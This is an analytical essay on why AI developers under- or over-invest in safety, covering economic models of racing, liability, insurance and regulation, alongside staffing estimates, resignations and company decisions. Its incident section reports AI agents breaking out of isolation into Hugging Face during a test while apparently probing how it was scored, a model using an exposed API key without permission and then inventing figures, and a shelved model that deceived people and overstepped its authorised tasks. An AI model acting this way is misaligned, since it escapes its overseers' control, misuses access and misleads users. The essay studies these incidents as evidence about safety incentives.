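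That is too much for the industry but not necessarily for anyone else. In the same example, the firms do about 3% less training than would be best for the industry and its customers together, even before counting the direct harm that accidents do to customers. If the products were closer substitutes, the firms would also do more training than is best for the industry and its customers together.

The developer has a different problem, which is that it bears the full cost of safety training but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that another round of training would cost it $3 million and save each of the five firms $1 million. The training is worth $5 million to the firms, but a developer with equal bargaining power gets only half of that through higher fees, so it would lose $500,000. The firms would be willing to pay for the training as a group, but each bargains alone, after the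 developer has decided how much to spend. If ρ is one half and the firms pay by subscription, the developer will do only about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit.

In this case, each firm makes up the difference with its own training, so the firms' products are no less safe. But money is wasted, because five firms each pay for something the developer could have done once. If the developer does so much training that the firms add none, it may invest too little or too much for the industry, because competition between the firms also raises what they will pay for a safer model.

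Tsoy's model explains why a developer with no liability and no reputation at stake would still pay for some safety work. It covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. The incentive depends on accidents that cost the developer's customers money. If criminals steal an AI model and use it to attack a hospital, a travel agency that buys from the developer loses nothing, so it will not pay a higher fee to prevent such attacks.

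### How a weak rule can make products less safe

A regulator might respond by setting a minimum level of safety for finished products. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that such a minimum can reduce safety. In their model, a developer brings a product to some level of safety, then a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, and each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

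Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally, and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.50, and makes a profit of 0.1875. If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the developer can do nothing and leave the specialist to add the whole 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and the product is slightly less safe than before. A weaker rule, with a minimum of 0.38, reduces safety further, to 0.38, which is about a quarter less than with no rule.

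Tsoy finds no such effect because the specialist in that model responds differently when the developer cuts back. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer does, so without a rule, a developer that cuts safety also cuts its own revenue. The rule removes this loss by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's firms make up the shortfall even without a rule, so a weak rule changes nothing. Which model is more accurate depends on whether the firms that adapt AI models make up for a developer's neglect, and neither paper tests this.

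Rules for both companies work better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without a rule, both companies would like to promise these levels, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had done its part. This could explain why some companies ask for regulation. However, the argument assumes that customers pay for the extra safety, so it gives only weak support for the idea that developers would welcome rules against harm to outsiders.

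### Research that rivals can copy

A developer may also hold back on safety because its discoveries help its competitors. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues more generally that the market fails because developers profit from speed and market share, while much of the return to society comes from withstanding shocks. The benefits of safety are spread over many people, but the company that slows down bears the costs. Mengesha applies this argument especially to preparing for incidents that prevention fails to stop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, so what developers do still depends largely on these incentives.

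Trout adds that safety research mostly produces ideas, which spread easily, and that new methods need a lot of money before anyone knows whether they work. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would reduce the expected loss of each of five developers by $4 million. The project is worth $20 million to the five together but only $4 million to the one that pays for it, so none of them funds it.

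However, rivals' accidents can also harm a developer. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, and its companies came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". If an accident at any AI developer would damage them all, a developer gains when its rivals copy its safety methods. In the example, suppose each safer rival is worth another $2 million to the developer that does the research. Its total gain is then $12 million and the project pays. Each developer would still prefer that another did the research, and most of the damage from a careless developer's accident can fall on its competitors, so a shared reputation only partly solves the problem.

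The spillover argument is strongest for basic research into new methods and much weaker for testing and securing a developer's own models, because competitors gain little directly from that work. If developers neglect it too, there must be another reason.

### Racing models

The best-known alternative explanation is that developers are racing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the classic model in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI system. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows its progress. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the probability that the world avoids disaster. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning, which pushes its rivals to cut theirs. If the teams know each other's abilities and get nothing when a rival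 wins, the leader adopts only as much safety as it can while staying ahead, and two equally able teams would take no precautions.

Later models changed who bears the risk and how long the race lasts. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds and safety costs more and takes longer, but the risk falls only on the developer that cuts corners, which gives each developer a self-interested reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that a catastrophe would hit everyone, whoever caused it. A developer then faces the same catastrophe whether or not it goes first, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision, and the developers race regardless.

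The catastrophe drops out only if waiting would not make it less likely. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, allows safety research to continue while a developer slows down, so a month's delay can reduce the danger. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly the probability of catastrophe, when that is small) by at least

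N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three developers, Gan's figures give

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

If one rule slowed all three developers together, they would accept the delay for a risk reduction of just 0.25%. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, which accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the remaining gap, and each hopes to take the prize from the others, which accounts for the other 7.5.

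In Gan's main scenario, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then set κ so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. Gan acknowledges that this partly builds in the large role of the prize.

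The model also fixes safety effort at 5% of computing power. Otherwise, because serving customers earns nothing in the model, developers would move the computing power they use for that into safety. The model is therefore much better evidence about why developers might go too fast than about why they might spend too little on safety. The 2016 model treated speed and safety spending as a single choice, but a real developer can hire more safety researchers and still refuse to delay a release.

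Testing whether the pressure to race works as these models assume requires human participants. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their unsafe choices depended on early momentum, what the opponent did and fear of falling behind, as well as their appetite for risk. This fits the earlier evidence on descriptive norms, since people cut corners partly because others do. But the game was simplified, and nobody has run such a test on people who run AI companies.

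### Making developers liable

The most direct way to make a developer care about other people's losses is to make it pay for them. Tsoy's model suggests that new liability, for example to injured people who could not have sued before, leads to more safety training if training can reduce most of the new cost. Otherwise, the liability mainly makes AI less profitable, which can lower safety spending. In the model, if a court instead moves part of the travel agencies' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees by the same amount and safety does not change.

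Trout concludes that limited assets are not the main problem for the industry, although the usual objection is that developers' assets may be too small. Trout asks which developers could pay $20 billion, about the most that insurers could cover. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors gave them more money. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in reserve.

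That conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure, which is an insurance limit and not an estimate of the damage. A company with $300 billion in assets that caused $1 trillion of harm would bear 30% of the loss, the same share as the plant owner in the earlier example. To recover damages, victims must also show who was responsible, which is hard when one company trained the model and another adapted it, and the courts must still be functioning after the catastrophe.

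### Requiring insurance

Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes. Existing policies probably cover most of the small accidents AI causes today, but they almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout would have developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. It would inspect its members and charge riskier ones more. It could also pay for safety research, since all the companies that benefit would share the cost.

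After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a body that inspects plants and a mutual insurer that covers only that body's members. The inspections now affect the premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation.

But the operators had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and it did not prevent the accident. Insurers in other industries have set premiums too low to win customers, or rewarded companies for ticking boxes. Insurers learn from claims, and there are none yet for an AI catastrophe, so they would have to judge developers by inspecting their precautions, without data on which precautions work. If the inspections are poor, compulsory cover could leave a developer with less reason to take care, as with Shavell's electric utility. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup with an obvious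 interest in the question, although it did not fund the research.

### Requiring developers to report

Laws can also make developers disclose their safety practices and incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The EU can fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million.

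Publicity might deter violations even when fines are small, as OSHA's press releases seem to have done where unions were strong. An AI developer's large customers and insurers could apply pressure as unions did, provided they care about the incidents. Incident reports would also give insurers and researchers some of the data they lack.

A reporting law can discourage developers from looking for dangerous behaviour, because those that look hard will have more to report than those that don't, just as a plant with honest workers records more near misses. Developers also have reasons to keep their published plans vague. Mengesha notes that companies resist precise commitments about when they will stop or slow down because these limit managers' freedom and weaken the company's position in negotiations.

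### Setting a minimum share for safety

A government could instead require every developer to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety. In Gan's model, raising that minimum from the usual 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. But the extra safety work makes speed less dangerous, so developers race faster, raising the share they spend on making models more capable from 50% to 75%. If they had kept to their original speed, the chance would have fallen to about 46%, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

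The practical difficulty is deciding what counts as safety work. If reducing the number of facts an AI system makes up qualifies, a developer could meet much of the requirement with work it would have done anyway to please customers. The rule would then raise reported spending without averting any severe incidents. A narrower definition would make this harder, but someone would have to audit compliance, and the definition might exclude useful work that nobody had thought of when writing it. Nobody knows the right share to require, either. Gan uses 25% to test the model, and a developer with few dangerous products might have no good use for that much safety research.

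### Agreeing to be careful

Developers could avoid some of these problems by agreeing among themselves, since each would lose less by slowing down if its rivals slowed too. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees all three. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

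The accord could improve the flow of information to boards. But it isn't legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed. The audits may lead to better safety work, but each developer still has as much to gain from getting ahead of its competitors as it did before.

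An agreement to limit speed would be harder to keep. In Gan's model, a developer that had promised to go at the common pace would gain by going faster, because another month of delay at that pace reduces the hazard by only 0.25%, far below the 8.25% reduction a racing developer would need to accept the delay. One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for all developers, because its rivals slow down only partway. Competition law may also stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

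Gan finds that the race would end if all developers immediately published everything they learned about making models more capable, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, they would be tempted to publish late or keep some research private, and foreign competitors could use whatever they published. Mengesha proposes a less demanding measure, a public register in which developers and governments would state in advance how they would respond to particular incidents, so that each could see what the others intend. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate agreements in which cooperation collapsed when people were unsure where the dangerous threshold lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate. AI developers disagree about where the dangerous threshold lies for AI.

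The nuclear operators did police each other, but only after they learned from an accident how much a careless competitor could harm them. They also had the backing of a regulator that could revoke a plant's licence.

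## What have AI developers done when safety work competed with products?

AI developers' actual decisions are better evidence of what they will do about safety than models of their incentives. The leading developers don't publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders have to rely on estimates of staff numbers, ratings by campaigners, and whatever becomes public when someone resigns, a product fails its tests or something goes wrong.

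### Staff, money and grades

In early 2026 a Bloomberg columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed on safety. They declined to answer, so the columnist had the business intelligence firm Glass.ai estimate the numbers from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety, about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed.

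The count could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai included people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, but probably missed employees whose profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low and again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic, with an estimated 119 safety staff, objected that all its key teams work on safety as part of their jobs. Even if the true total for the four companies were three times the estimate, it would be about 10% of their employees.

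In a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked developers how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+" and described a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions.

Even a company willing to disclose the share of its staff working on safety would have to decide what counts as safety work. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, of whom 100 study misaligned behaviour, 300 build filters against misuse, 600 protect its models and computers from theft, and 500 reduce factual errors. The share is 2% if only the first group counts, and rises to 8%, 20% and then 30% as the other groups are added in turn. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a broad view. According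 to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. Kroll, Smart and colleagues object in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that many approaches to AI safety confuse it with making the product work better.

Anthropic's plan to go public has revealed more about its finances, but little about safety. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports that computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. Training a model, testing it for dangerous behaviour and serving customers all use computing power, so nobody can work out how much of that total went to safety.

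The filing gives a rough idea of what stricter enforcement might cost. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that is $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Some of those customers are probably rival developers who train their own models on answers from Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop them, so only part of the lost revenue would be a cost of preventing harm.

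OpenAI's answers to the survey also include a spending figure. Its nonprofit foundation has promised $25 billion for curing disease and making society more resilient to AI, and in March 2026 it committed to investing at least $1 billion within a year. OpenAI did not say how much would go to each cause, and a foundation's grants are poor evidence of what the company does when a safety test delays a product.

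The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also has seven outside experts grade nine developers. In July 2026, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for "existential safety", which includes a company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in that category, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The grades measure how far companies fall short of the experts' standards, not how much harm another dollar would avert. Answering the institute's survey also counts towards the grade.

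The experts especially criticised broken promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits, and some now made pausing depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Yet companies have published more about safety. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that issued or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. The number of published plans is therefore a poor measure of how much developers have committed to do.

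### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known promise came from OpenAI, which in 2023 pledged 20% of its computing power to a new "Superalignment" team. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. In August 2024 another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that people who focused on the safety of very advanced AI were being "increasingly marginalized". OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

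The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" and none of what it bought later. If a company's computing power trebles every year, 20% of the original amount is less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. (Anthropic's spending on computing trebled in 2025.) A developer could therefore keep such a promise in full while safety research shrank to a very small part of its work.

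Interviews from the same period help explain why such teams struggled. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed people across the technology industry who worked on the fairness and accountability of AI systems. Interviewees said that their employers' usual performance measures gave this work little credit, and that employers often acted only under outside pressure. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) heard from staff who struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. These staff found it hard to express their results in the metrics their companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on.

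This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when a firm rewards output but cannot measure how carefully people work. However, people who agree to such interviews may be more frustrated than their colleagues, and most of them did not work at companies that train the most advanced models. The interviews are therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but they are not a reliable guide to how common it is at AI developers.

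Developers now test models for dangerous capabilities before release and publish the results, so a failed test can delay a launch. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring required about 20% more computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the monitoring covered everything OpenAI did, it would use about a sixth of the total, not far below the share OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023. But the monitoring is meant to detect problems in models OpenAI is already training or using, while the Superalignment team was supposed to prepare for models that didn't exist yet.

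### Resignations and dismissals

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon's post announcing the resignation received 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*.

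Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Coxon was therefore well placed to see how fast the companies were moving, but not necessarily how they treated requests from their safety teams.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models, resigned around the start of October and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He thinks new rules will not be enough without a change of culture. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, notes that Robinson worries mainly about ordinary failures and much less about extinction, so his criticism doesn't depend on the more extreme forecasts. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening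 its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, quit in February. In a farewell note, Sharma described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", Mint reports.

People who resign in protest are not typical of their colleagues. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, too many to judge their views from a handful of departures. Resignations could also understate concern, because employees who own valuable shares have a reason to stay and keep quiet. Robinson's and Sharma's statements are stronger evidence than a count of departures, since both had seen safety work from the inside, but neither gives figures that an outsider could check.

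On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how they had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He says that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

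Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A developer may have good reasons to control what its staff tell even a trusted evaluator. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. If they think a frank conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, they will have fewer such conversations, and the company will learn less about its own dangers. The three researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. American aviation separates safety reports from punishment to avoid discouraging people from speaking up.

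OpenAI continued to work with METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations whose assessors would work inside the company. The arrangements include discussions with employees and a procedure for settling disputes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public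 by building AI without safeguards*.

On 25 May OpenAI had already discovered that a model had found an exposed API key (a code that gives software access to a service) and used it without permission while answering a routine question about earnings in a California county. When the model still couldn't find the figures, it invented some. OpenAI described this and five other incidents in September, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The Future of Life Institute had also urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using new models widely inside the company before doing so rather than afterwards.

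The May incident resembles a near miss, since a model went beyond its permissions and apparently did little damage. Hindsight makes it too easy to see the incident as a warning of the break-in, as it did with the valve at Texas City. OpenAI's staff presumably see a lot of strange behaviour, and nobody has published how much of it leads to no harm. The institute's advice might not have helped, because the break-in happened during a test rather than in everyday use.

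Before July, better isolation of the agents would have appeared in OpenAI's accounts only as an expense. Afterwards the company faced an outside investigation, a lawsuit and questions from the public, which made some of the consequences of weak safeguards visible. The lawsuit may also make OpenAI pay for part of the harm, although a court has yet to decide whether the company was at fault.

By 19 August, OpenAI had paused some of its training of advanced models and introduced the monitoring that uses about 20% extra computing power. That is a large expense. For comparison, adding 20% to Anthropic's total computing spending in the first half of 2026 would have cost $1.8 billion, more than twice its operating loss of $693 million.

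In September OpenAI began publishing reports of its models' misbehaviour sooner, even before it had fixed the problem. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that OpenAI also now prepares a "safety case" before certain training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that earlier safety plans had focused on the risks of releasing finished models, and that companies now had to look at what happens during development. In November OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, including closed environments that contain models during research.

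The order of events suggests that the break-in caused at least some of this. But Coxon's resignation made the danger of AI a major public issue in the same period, and OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. Either could also have made the company more careful. OpenAI hasn't published what it spent on monitoring before July, so outsiders can't tell how much that spending rose.

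The rules on developers have changed less than the companies' own practices. The White House accord that six companies signed in September has no legal force. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that some developers are also trying to shape future laws in their favour. Wiblin criticises Anthropic for circulating a draft federal bill that would make it very hard for the government to halt dangerous training and would bar states from requiring developers to report incidents.

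### Models that developers held back

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it did poorly in safety tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) mentions the decision, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* gives details. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did not meet the company's alignment standards. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

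This shows that a safety test can stop a product at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will accept losses to protect outsiders, because a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Customers would have complained, and some might have sued. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's decisions are a better test. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.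 Most of the harm from a stolen or misused model would fall on outsiders, so these decisions look like prevention that the market does not fully reward.

The cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate but has a rough upper limit. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45%, or about $5.2 billion, in three months. If the training delay set all such growth back by six weeks, the company would lose around $2.4 billion in revenue a quarter. The true figure is probably far lower, because existing models still attract customers and the delay frees computing power to serve them.

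Anthropic was also in a strong position to wait. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments by the end of June, and Mowshowitz judged that it clearly had the best models available around the time of its October filing. The same delay would have done much more harm to a developer that was behind its rivals or short of money.

One company's 42-day training delay may have very little effect on the overall pace of AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimated effect is small because the company's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors don't stop. But the estimate covers only when those capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work might still prevent the theft of a model.

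Anthropic's decision went further than its written commitments. The company had weakened its pledge to pause unilaterally, and Mowshowitz read the October filing as meaning that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. The filing did mention a training delay over security concerns, which may have been the same decision. OpenAI also did more than it had promised. It had weakened its pledge too, but then paused some training in August, when Anthropic saw no need to follow. A firm promise would still help, because without one a company can choose to pause only when it has little to lose.

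### What each explanation predicts

If managers undervalue indirect benefits, developers should neglect even some safety work that would be profitable for them. Companies got lower grades for existential safety than for current harms. Anthropic, for example, got a D+ for existential safety and a B- for current harms. This seems to fit undervaluation, but managers who valued everything correctly would produce the same pattern if most of the harm from a catastrophe fell on other people. Controlling very advanced AI is also a harder problem, which could lower the grades however much a company spent. To detect undervaluation, someone would have to find safety work that was clearly profitable for the developer and see whether managers rejected it.

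Social norms should make developers imitate each other and respond to what their employees approve of. Some companies tied their pledges to what competitors would do, and after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Altman and Elon Musk voiced support. Both facts fit a descriptive norm, but they also fit the racing models, in which each company watches its rivals only to avoid losing to them. The evidence on employees separates these explanations a little better. Wiblin argues that developers behave better partly because they fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys". Such disapproval is an injunctive norm, and it is unusually powerful at AI developers because skilled researchers can easily move to a competitor. Losing them also directly costs the company money, so developers have a financial incentive to follow the norm too.

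The research on credit predicts that safety staff will win fewer promotions and smaller budgets than colleagues who build products. No developer publishes the figures that could confirm this, so the best evidence is the interviews from 2021 and 2023. The same research predicts that developers will prefer prevention that people can see. A public announcement of a pause earns credit immediately, while nobody outside the company notices a well-isolated test environment. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, an 84-page set of moral guidelines, has become central to the company's reputation, and Mint reports that one person wrote most of it. A good document may need only one main author, but the example shows that the attention a piece of safety work receives can be a poor guide to how many people worked on it.

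If delay is the main problem, safety effort should fall in quiet periods and jump after an incident. OpenAI's sequence of weaker pledges, a break-in and then expensive monitoring fits this pattern, but it is a single case with no figures for the earlier years. The break-in also gave OpenAI new information about what its agents could do, so even consistently attentive managers would have spent more afterwards. Several quiet years would provide a better test, because managers whose attention fades would cut the monitoring even though the models were just as dangerous.

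AI developers see small failures more often than refineries do. OpenAI reported six cases of unexpected behaviour in six months, whereas a refinery might go decades without an explosion. Frequent failures give managers a chance to learn which precautions work, but what they learn from a model that invents earnings figures may be of little use in stopping one from helping someone to build a weapon.

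Research on financial pressure suggests that developers will cut prevention when they need cash or are about to miss a target. Anthropic delayed its training run when it had plenty of cash and no quarterly forecasts from stock analysts to meet. This is consistent with Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that injuries rise when firms run short of money, but one case of restraint at a rich company can't show that a poorer one would have behaved differently.

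Anthropic may soon provide a better test by selling shares to the public. If it behaves like the firms that Caskey and Ozel studied, it should be less willing to delay a model in quarters when it is close to missing forecasts. Its structure might protect it from that pressure. According to its registration statement, a company controlled by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic will generally choose a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also by law weigh shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects. Founders who can't easily lose control can tolerate a bad quarter, as buyout firms sometimes can, but they may still want a high share price.

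No published study appears to have measured how managers at AI developers value prevention. Kroll and colleagues argue that incentives push effort towards making products work better because people see safety activities as a source of cost and delay. They base this on disasters such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and give no data on AI managers. The most useful records would be developers' internal ones, since safety and product teams regularly ask for staff and computing power. A researcher with access could compare how often managers granted each team's requests, how long the teams waited and what happened to the requests before a major launch. Each rejected safety request would be evidence of a specific preventive measure that the company had decided not to fund, like the valve at Texas City.
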